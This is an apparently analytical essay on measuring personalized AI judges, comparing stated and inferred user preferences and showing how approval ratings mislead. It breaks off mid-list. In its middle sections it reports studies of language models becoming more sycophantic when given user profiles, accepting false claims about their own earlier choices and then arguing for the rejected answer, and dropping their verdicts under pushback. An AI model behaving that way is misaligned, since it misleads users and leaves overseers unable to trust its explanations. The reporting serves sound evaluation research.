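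Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the same argument to models that learn preferences from comparisons. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, people assume that she liked the small classes, not that she prefers names near the start of the alphabet. A standard Bradley–Terry model treats both reasons as equally plausible. A judge trained on Marta's clicks could score well on more of her clicks without having found the right reason.

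These arguments don't justify trusting statements over choices in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they acknowledge that nobody can measure true preferences. They also note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when a person has practiced a lot in a predictable setting. Someone who has read thousands of AI responses may recognize a good one faster than she can explain why it is good.

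### How a second reading can reverse the result

Another invented user, Daniel, has written "Always tell me what could go wrong." He makes 100 comparisons, each with exactly one response that covers the risks. In 70 of them, that response is also the longer one, and he picks it every time. In the other 30, the shorter response covers the risks, but he picks the longer one 20 times.

A stated judge that always picks the response covering the risks is right in all 70 easy cases and 10 of the conflicts, so it scores 80%. A judge that always picks the longer response is right in the same 70 easy cases and 20 of the conflicts, so it scores 90%.

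Now Daniel rereads all 100 pairs carefully. He keeps his 70 easy picks, but in 20 of the 30 conflicts he now prefers the response that covers the risks. With both judges unchanged, the stated judge scores 90% and the length judge 80%.

The 70 easy cases raise both scores and reveal nothing about which judge is better. If c is the share of comparisons in which the two cues conflict, and p is the share of those in which the user follows length, then

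length judge's accuracy − stated judge's accuracy = c(2p − 1), when the user follows both cues wherever they agree.

On the first reading, the difference is 0.3 × (2 × 2/3 − 1), or 10 points. On the second, p falls to 1/3 and the difference becomes −10 points. This reversal requires Daniel to change only ten of his 100 picks, though all in the same direction. In the retest described earlier, people who repeated their choices after three days changed about a third of them. Thirty conflicts are also too few to settle the matter on either reading, since McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.10 for a split of 20 to 10.

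If a developer trained a new inferred judge on Daniel's careful picks, with length and coverage of risks as features, the judge would learn to give more weight to coverage of risks. It would then do as well as the stated judge on a test made of careful picks. An inferred judge reflects whatever procedure produced the choices it was trained on, so it won't necessarily favour length.

Daniel's careful picks may not show what he really wants, because rereading can itself influence his choice. If he remembers his instruction, he may pick the response that covers the risks to be consistent with it. He may also give weight to warnings that he would skip in daily use. His quick reading may be closer to how he uses the assistant, and the longer responses may have contained something useful that his instruction never mentioned. His quick picks might be the better test for a judge that chooses between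 casual answers, while his careful picks are probably better when he wants help deciding whether to sign a lease.

### What people say matters and what they reward

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on stated preferences and ratings of AI responses. Their October 2026 study covers 1,396 PRISM participants who rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of seven attributes, such as being factual, safe or creative. Several models answered each opening prompt, so the researchers could compare responses to the same request.

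The starting point is the lens model of judgment, which grew out of psychologist Egon Brunswik's work. A reader cannot directly observe whether a response is informative, so she infers it from cues such as its length or the number of figures it contains. Psychologists can estimate how much weight each cue has in someone's judgments and compare it with the weight the person reports. A poor match could mean that people don't know what drives their judgments or that they judge inconsistently. It could also mean that the researcher measured a cue, such as length, when the person was talking about a quality, such as informativeness.

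To test this last explanation, Chen and colleagues measured the seven attributes in more than one way. They first used features of the text. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted numbers and capitalized words per 100 words. If stated priorities guide ratings, participants who rate factuality as more important should give more credit for this feature, but they did not detectably do so. The average effect across the seven attributes was 0.09 rating points (standard error 0.08).

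For the second measure, the researchers scored each attribute using other participants' ratings of the model that wrote the response. The average effect was now 0.93 points, with a standard error of 0.23, so people who cared more about an attribute did give higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. When the researchers mismatched priorities and attributes, for example by pairing one attribute's importance with another's ratings, the average effect was close to zero. Part of the improvement may come from averaging many people's ratings for each model, which removes noise that affects a feature of a single text. Even so, a judge that measured "be factual" by counting the numbers in a response would have wrongly treated that stated preference as uninformative.

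Length had the strongest association with ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, while the density of numbers and names had almost no relation to perceived factuality. A participant who asks for facts and then rewards length may therefore be acting on her stated priority, with length as an imperfect cue, rather than only showing the sort of bias that an inferred judge would exploit. In the terms used above, length can belong to w as well as to b, and ratings alone don't show how much belongs to each.

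Participants could also write comments after each conversation, and these were more informative than the importance ratings about how much weight participants gave length. The researchers searched the comments for requests for shorter or longer responses. Participants who had asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight. The researchers estimated that someone who asked for this in all of their other conversations would give length no positive weight, although very few people came close to that. The association also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes had no detectable relation to the weight they gave length.

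So the wording of a stated preference matters. A judge can check whether the next response is "too long", but a high rating for "helpful" leaves it to work out which responses count as helpful. Participants also gave the importance ratings before seeing any responses, whereas they wrote the comments after reading and rating several. The comments therefore came from nearly the same task as the test, which may partly explain why they did better.

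### Six conversations per person were not enough

Chen and colleagues then tested how well each kind of information predicts held-out choices. They used 1,309 participants with at least four conversations each and held out whole conversations. A pooled baseline put 65.8% of the response pairs in the right order. They added each source of personal information to this baseline in turn, so methods that used stated preferences and methods that used past ratings had the same access to shared cues such as length.

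| Change to the pooled baseline | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings, matched with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Importance ratings, matched with perceived attributes | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Personal weights learned from other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
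| Personal taste for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Stronger pooled model, no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The importance ratings did not detectably improve accuracy. The comments were the only personal source whose interval lay above zero, but their gain of 0.13 points is about one extra correct pair in 770. Even this gain could be luck, because the intervals are not corrected for the 12 comparisons the researchers made. A better pooled model raised accuracy by more than eight times as much.

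The shared-task mechanism predicts that personal weights learned from past ratings should have done better, but they did not. Chen and colleagues also made six direct comparisons between past ratings and importance ratings. Past ratings were clearly better in only one, mainly because the importance ratings in that comparison had lowered accuracy.

Participants did differ in how much they rewarded length, with weights averaging 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would prefer shorter responses, all else being equal. The pooled baseline already favours longer responses, as the other 91% would, so giving them a personal weight on length changes the verdict only when other features nearly offset the effect of length.

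The researchers also could not estimate an individual's weights with any precision, and an inferred judge can use a personal habit only after it has enough choices to detect it. The median person had six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights separately from each half, the correlation between the two sets of estimates averaged only 0.02. In simulations with personal differences as large as those they had estimated, the correlation for length was still only 0.04. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with more data, it would take roughly 65 conversations per person to reach a reliability of 0.5 for length.

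More choices per user may not be enough either. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personalization with a median of 225 comparisons per user. Held-out accuracy tends to favour inferred preferences, but their advantage can be too small to detect when histories are short or the pooled baseline is strong.

### Which emails people want help with

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion in favour of inferring preferences from behaviour. They asked 50 people who regularly handle email at work to imagine that they were project managers. In each comparison, participants saw descriptions of two incoming requests and chose which reply they would rather have an AI draft. Each person made 15 comparisons, 750 in total.

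The 16 requests covered every combination of four features: urgent or not, high or low effort, important or less important sender, and routine or novel. The researchers estimated how strongly participants as a group preferred help with each request, then correlated those estimates with the features. The correlation was 0.597 for effort, 0.244 for sender, 0.244 for whether the request was routine or novel, and about zero for urgency. When participants ranked the four features by importance at the end, urgency came first with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18.

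Lai and colleagues then built three simple rules for predicting the choices. The first weighted all four features equally and matched 58.9% of them. The second used stated weights (40% for urgency, 30% for effort, 20% for sender and 10% for type) and matched 57.7%. The third used behavioural weights (0% for urgency, 55% for effort, and 22.5% each for sender and type) and matched 61.3%. The researchers conclude that asking users what they want misleads designers.

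The behavioural weights come from the same 750 comparisons that produced the score. Dividing each correlation by the sum of the correlations gives exactly 55%, 22.5%, 22.5% and zero. The researchers describe no separate test set for these rules, so the 61.3% measures how well the behavioural weights fit the choices they were derived from, not held-out accuracy. The stated weights were not derived from those choices.

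This probably inflates the score only slightly, because four weights can't memorize 750 comparisons. But the lead over the stated weights is only 3.6 points, or 27 comparisons, so even a small inflation matters. Lai and colleagues also trained four machine-learning models on the same features and tested them on comparisons left out of training. These scored between 58.0% and 60.5%, which is 0.3 to 2.8 points above the stated rule. This test was still easy for inferred preferences, because there were only 120 possible pairs of requests. Each pair came up about six times on average, so the training data usually included other participants' choices on the pair being predicted.

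The stated weights may also misrepresent what participants said. Average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18 are nearly a tie, yet the rule gives urgency a third more weight than effort. The survey question was how important each feature was for "an email worth drafting", which some participants could have taken to mean an email that deserves a reply. Participants also answered after making their choices, so their answers don't show how well preferences stated in advance would have worked.

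The study still provides decent evidence that effort mattered more to these participants than they realized, and urgency less. They mentioned urgency in 66% of their reflections at the end but in only 20% of the reasons they gave when choosing. The study has limited relevance to personalized judges, though, because it uses one set of weights for all 50 people, and the participants chose between tasks to hand to an AI rather than between two AI responses.

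### Readers' tastes in fiction and poetry

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) compare the two sources more fairly for individual users. They asked 60 people about their reading habits, their favourite genres and the importance of qualities such as original style or rich characters. Each person then compared 100 pairs of short literary texts and chose one from each. The survey came first, so the answers could not be explanations of choices already made. Three people judged each pair and agreed only slightly more often than chance, which left plenty of room for personal taste.

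The headline result, that a model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy, is inflated because the researchers tested the model on those ten pairs after each of ten passes through the training data and kept the best score. A model that guessed at random after every pass would average about 74% on its best attempt. The real model's predictions will have been similar from one pass to the next, so the true inflation is smaller, but 75.8% is still not a usable estimate of how well the model would predict new choices. A simple regression, also trained on a reader's own choices but without this selection step, reached about 62%.

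A cleaner comparison gives the same judge different information. Chung and colleagues gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, a reader's survey answers and demographic details, and it matched 61.4% of that reader's choices. It also matched 61.4% when given a profile that another model had inferred from 90 of the reader's choices. With both, it matched 61.3%, and with only five past choices as examples, about 56%.

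Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences had limited use for predicting choices. That is fair if the standard is 75.8%, but in the o4-mini comparison the survey did as well as 90 choices, even though the test consisted entirely of choices. Neither score shows how much the information about each reader improved the predictions, because the researchers did not report how accurately o4-mini predicts the same readers' choices without it. If o4-mini already scored 60% from general literary taste, neither the survey nor the 90 choices added much.

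Another of their models used a reader's survey answers to predict the weights of a regression. Its accuracy was 63.4% on readers whose choices were not in its training data, slightly better than the regressions trained on readers' own choices. It was trained on data from many other readers, so some of that accuracy must come from tastes that readers share. Still, it could make predictions for a new user before that user had compared anything, which an inferred judge cannot do.

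### When the labels come from statements

Held-out accuracy favours the judge whose source of preferences more closely resembles the test labels. These labels are usually choices, which helps a judge based on inferred preferences. Researchers can also use users' statements as labels, which helps a judge based on stated preferences instead.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of baseball's strike zone, which the rule book defines as a rectangle but umpires call as a shorter, wider oval. A robot umpire trained on past calls would learn the oval. It would be more accurate than a robot that follows the rule book if the test labels were further calls by umpires, but less accurate if the labels came from measuring the ball's path against the rectangle.

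A developer could do the same with Marta. Suppose a language model writes two responses to each of her questions, one that obeys "Short answers, no flattery" and one that ignores it, and the developer marks the first as correct. The stated judge will be right nearly every time. The crude inferred judge always picks the longer response, which wins on Marta's own clicks but will be wrong nearly every time on this test, so the ranking reverses even though Marta and both judges are unchanged.

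Personalized RewardBench works much like this, so a judge that sees the list of needs has something close to the answer key. High accuracy there shows that the judge can apply a stated preference, but not that the user would pick the same response.

A description inferred from choices can have the same advantage if it comes from the pair being tested. In a check on their analysis, Chung and colleagues had a language model rate both texts in a pair on features such as suspense or vivid imagery. They subtracted the rejected text's ratings from the chosen text's and showed the result to outsiders as a preference profile. The outsiders judged which text fitted the profile, and a majority picked the reader's choice for 90% of the 70 pairs. Each profile already contained the answer for its own pair, so this result shows that people can read the profile correctly. Predicting the reader's next choice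 would require a profile built from other pairs.

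## Asking the user to endorse verdicts, explanations and profiles

A researcher who doubts that Marta's clicks show what she wants can show her the judge's verdicts, explanations or profile of her and ask whether she agrees. Unlike testing the judge on choices it hasn't seen, this lets her object. But it can also lead her to agree with verdicts she would not have chosen herself, which people do surprisingly often.

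### What exactly the user approves

When the judge picks the 200-word response about the wine stain, the researcher can ask Marta, "Is this the response you would prefer?" Yes-or-no answers give an *approval rate*, the share of verdicts she accepts. Ratings from 1 to 7 give an average, and the researcher has to decide whether a 5 counts as approval.

The judge may also give a reason, such as "You like answers that cover every step." The researcher then asks Marta whether that is why she would prefer the response, and reports the share of explanations she accepts or her average rating of them. In PRISM, participants gave their own reasons instead. After each conversation, as Chen and colleagues describe, they rated from 1 to 100 how important each of seven attributes had been in choosing their favourite response. A researcher could compare a judge's explanation with ratings like these, so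 the user never reacts to the judge's wording.

To evaluate a profile, we can reuse a question from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). In that study, language models guessed 38 people's personality and political views from two weeks of chats, and each person was then asked how accurately the guess described them. "Very accurate" scored +2, "somewhat accurate" +1, the two inaccurate answers −1 and −2, and declining to guess 0. By this measure, GPT-4.1 Mini had a somewhat accurate picture of the political views of 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 of 45%. An average score would be harder to interpret, because a model that never guesses gets 0, and so does one that is very accurate about half the users and very inaccurate about the rest. If the profile is a rubric, the user can keep or delete each item, and the score is the share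 she keeps.

A user who approves of a verdict, an explanation or a profile may not approve of the other two. Marta might agree with the verdict for the 200-word response because that response covers dried stains, but reject the judge's explanation that she enjoys praise. She might also accept a profile that reads "wants short answers", even though a judge that followed it would have picked the shorter response.

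### How approval can exceed accuracy

Suppose Marta makes 200 new choices in private. Some days later, the researcher shows her the judge's verdict on each pair and asks whether she approves.

| Judge's verdict | She approves | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches her earlier choice | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Goes against her earlier choice | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The judge's accuracy is 70%, but its approval rate is 81%, because Marta approves 60% of the verdicts that went against her own choice. A reader who saw only the approval rate would think the judge was wrong about one time in five, when it is wrong nearly one time in three as measured by her private choices.

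Approval also responds weakly to improvements in the judge. Let A be the judge's accuracy, h the share of matching verdicts that Marta approves (90%) and f the share of mismatched verdicts that she approves (60%). Then

approval rate = hA + f(1 − A) = f + (h − f)A.

With these values, a judge that flips a coin gets 75% approval and a perfect judge gets 90%. Raising accuracy by ten percentage points raises approval by only three, which is about one standard error with 200 verdicts.

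The values of h and f can also differ between judges. Suppose a second judge is right on only 60% of the comparisons but gives more persuasive explanations, so that Marta approves 95% of its matching verdicts and 75% of the others. Its approval rate is 87%, six points higher than that of the more accurate judge.

Marta's rejections are more informative than her approvals. The first judge is wrong in 30% of its verdicts overall, compared with 63% of those she rejects (24 of 38) and 22% of those she approves (36 of 162). A developer looking for errors should start with the verdicts she rejects.

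The 36 approvals in the second row need not all be mistakes on Marta's part. She may have chosen hastily the first time, or she may find both responses acceptable and see no reason to object. In the three-day retest described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices. If Marta were equally consistent and chose again without seeing the verdicts, her new choices would agree with about 95 of the 140 verdicts that matched her first choices and 19 of the 60 that didn't, for a total of 114. She approves 162, so ordinary inconsistency can't explain the result, but several well-studied habits could.

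### Ratings that drift toward a displayed prediction

MovieLens, a film website run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, predicts how a user will rate a film. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley et al., 2003) tested whether displaying the prediction changes the rating. In one experiment, users re-rated films while the site displayed a "prediction" that sometimes differed from their earlier rating. Their new ratings tended to move toward the displayed number. According to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*, some switched from negative to positive, or the reverse. In another experiment, users rated films for the first time, and their ratings also moved toward the prediction, whether or not the researchers had skewed it.

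Sami (2009) notes in the lecture *Explanations and Interface Variations* that about 60% of the repeated ratings were consistent with the originals, and that consistency rose when the site displayed an accurate prediction. If a researcher shows Marta the judge's verdicts while measuring her repeat rate, she may look more consistent than she is, which would make the accuracy ceiling look too high.

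In two laboratory experiments in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and the displayed rating influenced theirs. This makes poor memory a less likely explanation for the drift for films that people saw long ago. The influence grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the displayed rating. It also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so people might approve the same verdict more readily from a judge they believe to be advanced.

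Drift has limits, though. Cosley and colleagues found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, and that users who received inaccurate predictions were less satisfied. Marta would probably stop approving of a bad enough judge eventually, but she could go on approving of a moderately bad one for some time.

### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also approve an outcome because they do not notice that it differs from what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

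Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those they reported in an interview at the end, the total was at most 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice. Participants' explanations for swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. In some, they mentioned features that only the swapped face had, and in others they described the face they had originally picked. Johansson and colleagues call this effect *choice blindness*.

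The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched samples of jam and tea after shoppers had chosen one. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty paid annotators each compared 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, they were then shown the response they had rejected, told it was the one they had chosen, and asked to justify it. They objected in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

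In one case, an annotator chose a response explaining why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The page then displayed the rejected response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the annotator praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The 9% figure probably understates how many people noticed something. Wu counted a detection only if the annotator wrote that the displayed response was not the one they had selected. Nine annotators who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. This hardly matters for an approval rate, because a user who has doubts but clicks "yes" still counts as approving.

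Two differences should make Marta more critical than the annotators were. They saw only one response on the justification page, whereas she could see both. The page also told them that the choice was their own, while she knows that the verdict came from a judge and so has less reason to defend it. Even so, the experiments give reason to doubt that she would object every time a verdict contradicted her earlier choice.

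### Reasons that sound right

Endorsing an explanation is harder than endorsing a verdict, because Marta has to know why she prefers a response. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments. In Chen and colleagues' summary, people explain their judgments with theories about what plausibly matters, and the explanations are accurate when the theories happen to be right.

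Wu describes their best-known example, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. They cited differences in quality that did not exist. This pattern shows that position influenced the group, but not which individuals were affected. Choice blindness experiments can identify individual cases, because a person who cites a feature found only in the swapped face cannot be describing the original choice.

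Suppose the judge tells Marta that she prefers a response because it covers every step. That is a sensible reason, so she agrees, even if she actually preferred the response for its tidy layout. Her approval shows that she finds the explanation plausible, which is a much lower standard than being correct.

A user's own reasons can still be informative. Chen and colleagues found that the reasons PRISM participants gave for their choices reflected how they perceived the responses more than the features researchers could measure in the text. Someone who says "I chose it because it was helpful" may be accurately reporting an impression without knowing which features produced it. The reasons also correlated only weakly with the priorities participants had stated in advance, so participants were not simply repeating their earlier statements.

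The judge's explanation may not give the real reason for its verdict either. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two responses, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. With their original reasoning still in the context, nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the first answer contained only a choice and no reasoning, acceptance rose significantly in four models. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. A model that accepts the claim can then argue fluently for the response it rejected, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

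Letting Marta argue with the judge is also a problem, because models often abandon their choices when challenged. Wu told 13 of the models, truthfully this time, which response they had picked, but added that the other one was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched its choice in 91.4% of cases. If a researcher collects Marta's approval after she has persuaded the judge to change its verdict, the judge will appear to have understood her when it has only repeated her opinion.

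### Descriptions that fit almost everyone

Users can approve of a profile that contains nothing specific to them. Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) demonstrated this with an introductory psychology class. A week after testing the students, Forer gave each one a personality description and asked them to rate its accuracy from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The descriptions were identical, and he took most of the statements from an astrology book. Dickson and Kelly's review *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (1985) reports an average rating of 4.3. Nobody gave a rating below 2, and only five students gave one below 4.

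Forer objected that a statement can be true of everyone and therefore useless for telling people apart. In an AI user's profile, "Values clear answers that address the question" has this defect. Marta would be right to call it accurate, but it would not help a judge predict where her choices differ from other people's.

People also accept invented descriptions of themselves from an AI system. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people completed sham personality and astrology assessments and played an investment game. They then read made-up predictions about their investing, supposedly from AI, astrology or personality psychology. The baseline validity rating for a positive AI prediction was 5.1 out of 7 in the study's statistical model. Participants rated the predictions as slightly more personalized than valid. Participants who scored higher on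 analytical thinking were not detectably more sceptical of the AI predictions.

*Divination by Prompt* (2026) describes a similar reaction outside the laboratory. Chinese social media users ask the language model DeepSeek to tell their fortunes, and many of those who give a clear opinion call the results highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The study attributes this partly to vague statements that readers fit to their own lives, and partly to selective reporting, since strikingly accurate readings make better posts than inaccurate ones. Feedback from voluntary buttons may be skewed in the same way, because users are more likely to respond when a profile is surprisingly accurate.

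The effect persists when a model replaces the user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a language model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. A second model, judging personalization, gave the first model's responses an average of 1.78, more than double the 0.81 for ordinary responses, though both scores are very low on a scale that goes up to 10.

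### Why endorsement tends to favour stated preferences

Suppose Marta's stated and inferred judges both pick the same response. The stated judge's explanation is "You asked for short answers without flattery," and the inferred judge's is "You chose a response with this format in 14 of 20 similar cases." She recognizes the first at once because it repeats her own instruction. She can't check the second against her memory, and she may not like what it implies about how she chooses.

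The same advantage applies to profiles. Marta will usually approve a profile that repeats her own instruction, and her approval adds little information beyond what she already wrote. But none of the experiments above gave people identical verdicts with both kinds of explanation, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

Flattery can help an inferred profile win a user's endorsement. The same 40 choices could support "appreciates thorough, well-reasoned answers" or "picks whichever answer looks longer". Marta would probably prefer the first description even if the second predicted her choices better. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, participants who received negative predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid than other participants rated positive ones. The researchers assigned the predictions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. But success may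 have seemed more likely than failure after the investment game, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of flattery alone.

A developer who selects profiles based on user approval would therefore tend to keep the vague and flattering ones, which could also affect the assistant that later uses them. Jain and colleagues studied a related risk, *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to be too agreeable or to mirror the user's views too closely. Their 38 participants, all students at US colleges, sent a chatbot an average of 90 everyday queries each over two weeks.

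The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted the requests from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. A sixth model, GPT-4o, classified the responses and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

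Each model answered without any context, with a participant's conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had extracted from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic responses without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
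| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Jain and colleagues suggest that the large increases in sycophancy with memory profiles may come more from an instruction in the same prompt, which told the model to personalize its response, than from the information about the user. Unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user also increased sycophancy in three models, by 5 to 15 points. Participants' ratings of how accurately a model had described their personality had no detectable relation to how sycophantic its advice was.

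The study measured advice rather than approval of profiles, so it does not show that sycophancy raises endorsement. But an assistant that becomes more agreeable when it has a profile may also explain its verdicts more agreeably, and Marta could approve the explanation for its tone. For this reason, a researcher shouldn't let the same personalized assistant explain its verdicts and collect the user's opinion of them.

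Jain and colleagues also had participants rate how well explanations of political topics reflected their own views. When participants thought a model had described their politics accurately, they rated its personalized explanations as closer to their views. For each extra point of perceived accuracy, these ratings were 0.20 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini, on a four-point scale. Some of this link could come from people who rate everything highly, because the regression did not adjust for that tendency. The same problem arises whenever researchers correlate users' approval of a profile with their approval of verdicts.

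### What a user can say that her choices cannot show

These biases are a reason to be careful with endorsement, but some errors can't be detected without it. If the longer response was also the more complete one in all of Marta's comparisons, her choices can't show whether she wanted length or completeness. If asked, she can say, "I want the missing step, and I don't care how long the answer is."

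She can do this even if Nisbett and Wilson are right. She may not know why she picked a past response, but she doesn't need to know that to say whether the judge should reward length, which is a question about what she wants the judge to do. She could still answer badly, for example by underestimating how often she needs detail. And she can't answer at all unless she knows what the judge has concluded about her. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that a model's inferences should be expressed in words for this reason, since people cannot inspect, contest or correct an inference that exists only as numbers.

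If an agent speaks for Marta while she is away, she also has a claim to decide how its profile represents her, whatever her clicks predict. She might accept that a model has correctly inferred her politics from two weeks of questions and still refuse to let it use the inference. Her refusal would not be evidence that the inference was wrong, and a developer can respect it without treating her approval rate as a measure of accuracy.

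### Controls that make approval more informative

The simplest control is to have the user choose before she sees the verdict, as Marta did in the table. Without her private choices, the researcher would have only the 81%. If the user sees the verdict seconds after choosing, she may just restate her choice, and her approval will then give no information beyond the judge's accuracy. Waiting several days to show her the verdict makes this less likely.

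The researcher can wait again, then show her the 36 pairs for which she approved a verdict against her earlier choice, this time without the verdicts. If she returns to her original choice, the displayed verdict probably swayed her. If she keeps the new one, she may have noticed something she missed the first time, or the verdict's influence may have lasted. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices. Repeating some pairs for which she never saw a verdict would show how often she changes her mind anyway.

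Another control is to reverse some verdicts. On a random share of comparisons, the researcher shows the opposite of the judge's pick, with an equally polished explanation written for it. Wu's experiment provides a template, with swaps in four of every 20 comparisons, although Wu reversed the annotators' choices and this control reverses the judge's verdicts. For a judge with accuracy A, the reversed verdict matches the user's choice with probability 1 − A. If h and f stay the same, then

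approval of real verdicts − approval of reversed verdicts = (h − f)(2A − 1).

For the judge in the table, the difference is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 points. Marta would approve 81% of the real verdicts and 69% of the reversed ones, so most of the 81% reflects her willingness to approve whatever she sees. A difference of zero could mean that the judge is no better than a coin flip or that Marta approves everything. Her private choices would distinguish these cases.

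One user rarely provides enough data for this test. With 160 real and 40 reversed verdicts, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so a 12-point gap could be due to chance. More reversals would reduce this error but would also be easier to notice. Johansson and colleagues found that people become suspicious after detecting a swap, and repeated their analysis without the trials that followed a first detection. The method also deceives participants, so they need a full explanation afterwards, like the one Wu gave.

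For profiles, the researcher can show each user her own profile and a stranger's without saying which is which. If users approve 85% of their own profiles and 75% of strangers' profiles, only 10 points come from information about the person. The other 75 come from the profile being vague, flattering or true of most people. In Forer's class the difference would have been zero because every student received the same profile.

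Detecting even a 10-point difference takes a fairly large study. Suppose 100 users each judge both profiles, and 18 approve only their own while 8 approve only the stranger's. If the profiles contain no personal information, the exact McNemar test described earlier gives a probability of about 0.08 for a split at least this uneven.

Asking users which of two profiles, their own or another user's, describes them better avoids the problem that they may readily approve both. If both owners choose between the same two profiles, this comparison also has an exact baseline of 50%. Suppose neither profile contains personal information, but one is more appealing, and anyone would choose it with probability p. Its owner picks her own profile with probability p, and the other owner picks his with probability 1 − p, so the average is 50% whatever p is.

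Spohn and colleagues cancel out a model judge's style bias in a similar way. They create artificial users and randomly assign each kind of user a preferred response style, with every style equally likely to be wanted or unwanted. A model that ignores the user's history then has an expected win rate of exactly 50%, even if the judge systematically favors certain styles.

Comparing the user's profile with a stranger's doesn't remove the advantage of a judge that repeats the user's own words. Marta would recognize her own phrase "Short answers, no flattery" among a hundred profiles. She might also recognize an inferred profile because it mentions wool jumpers, which have nothing to do with how she likes her answers. To reduce both problems, the researcher can have one model rewrite all the profiles in the same style, remove topics that identify the user and keep the profiles similar in length.

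The last control tests whether an explanation helps the user understand the judge. Marta reads the judge's profile of her, or several of its explanations, then predicts its verdicts on new comparisons. The judge in the table agrees with her 70% of the time, so she could predict 70% of its verdicts just by naming her own favourites. The researcher should measure how much her predictions improve after she reads the profile or explanations, especially on pairs where the judge disagrees with her.

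If Marta approves an explanation but cannot predict the judge any better after reading it, she liked the explanation but did not learn from it how the judge decides. This test favours simple judges, though. She needs only a one-sentence explanation to predict a judge that always picks the shorter response, while a more accurate judge that weighs twenty features may remain hard to predict even with an honest explanation.

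## Studies that measured both prediction and endorsement

Few researchers have measured both accuracy and endorsement in the same people, which is necessary to find out whether the two always rise together. If they do, a developer could measure whichever is easier. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured both for models that predict a person's choices. These models are judges, although they chose between films or moral positions instead of AI responses. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared systems that write responses, and then tested a judge on the same conversations.

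### Editing an inferred profile

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran one experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 people and another on films with 449. Before the experiments, a language model wrote reasons for choosing each option in many sample pairs and condensed them into ten dimensions per domain, such as suspense and emotional depth for films, and privacy and moral integrity for dilemmas. The researchers then fitted a formula that scores any option on each dimension from a numerical representation of its text.

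Each participant made 20 choices, picking either the film they would rather watch "right now" or the action that was "more ethical or understandable" of two. About a third of them did nothing else. After each choice, the others saw three sentences stating what the model inferred from it on the dimensions where the two options differed most. One group could affirm or remove each sentence, and another could set its strength to one of five levels.

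The researchers fitted two judges to each person. In the groups that gave feedback, one judge used the choices and the feedback, and the other used only the choices. In the choice-only group, one judge used the ten named dimensions and the other used ten random combinations of the same underlying numbers.

They compared each pair of judges in three ways:

- For accuracy, they fitted a judge to 19 of the person's choices, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for all 20.
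- For the profile, participants saw both judges' summaries of them and said on a six-point scale which they preferred.
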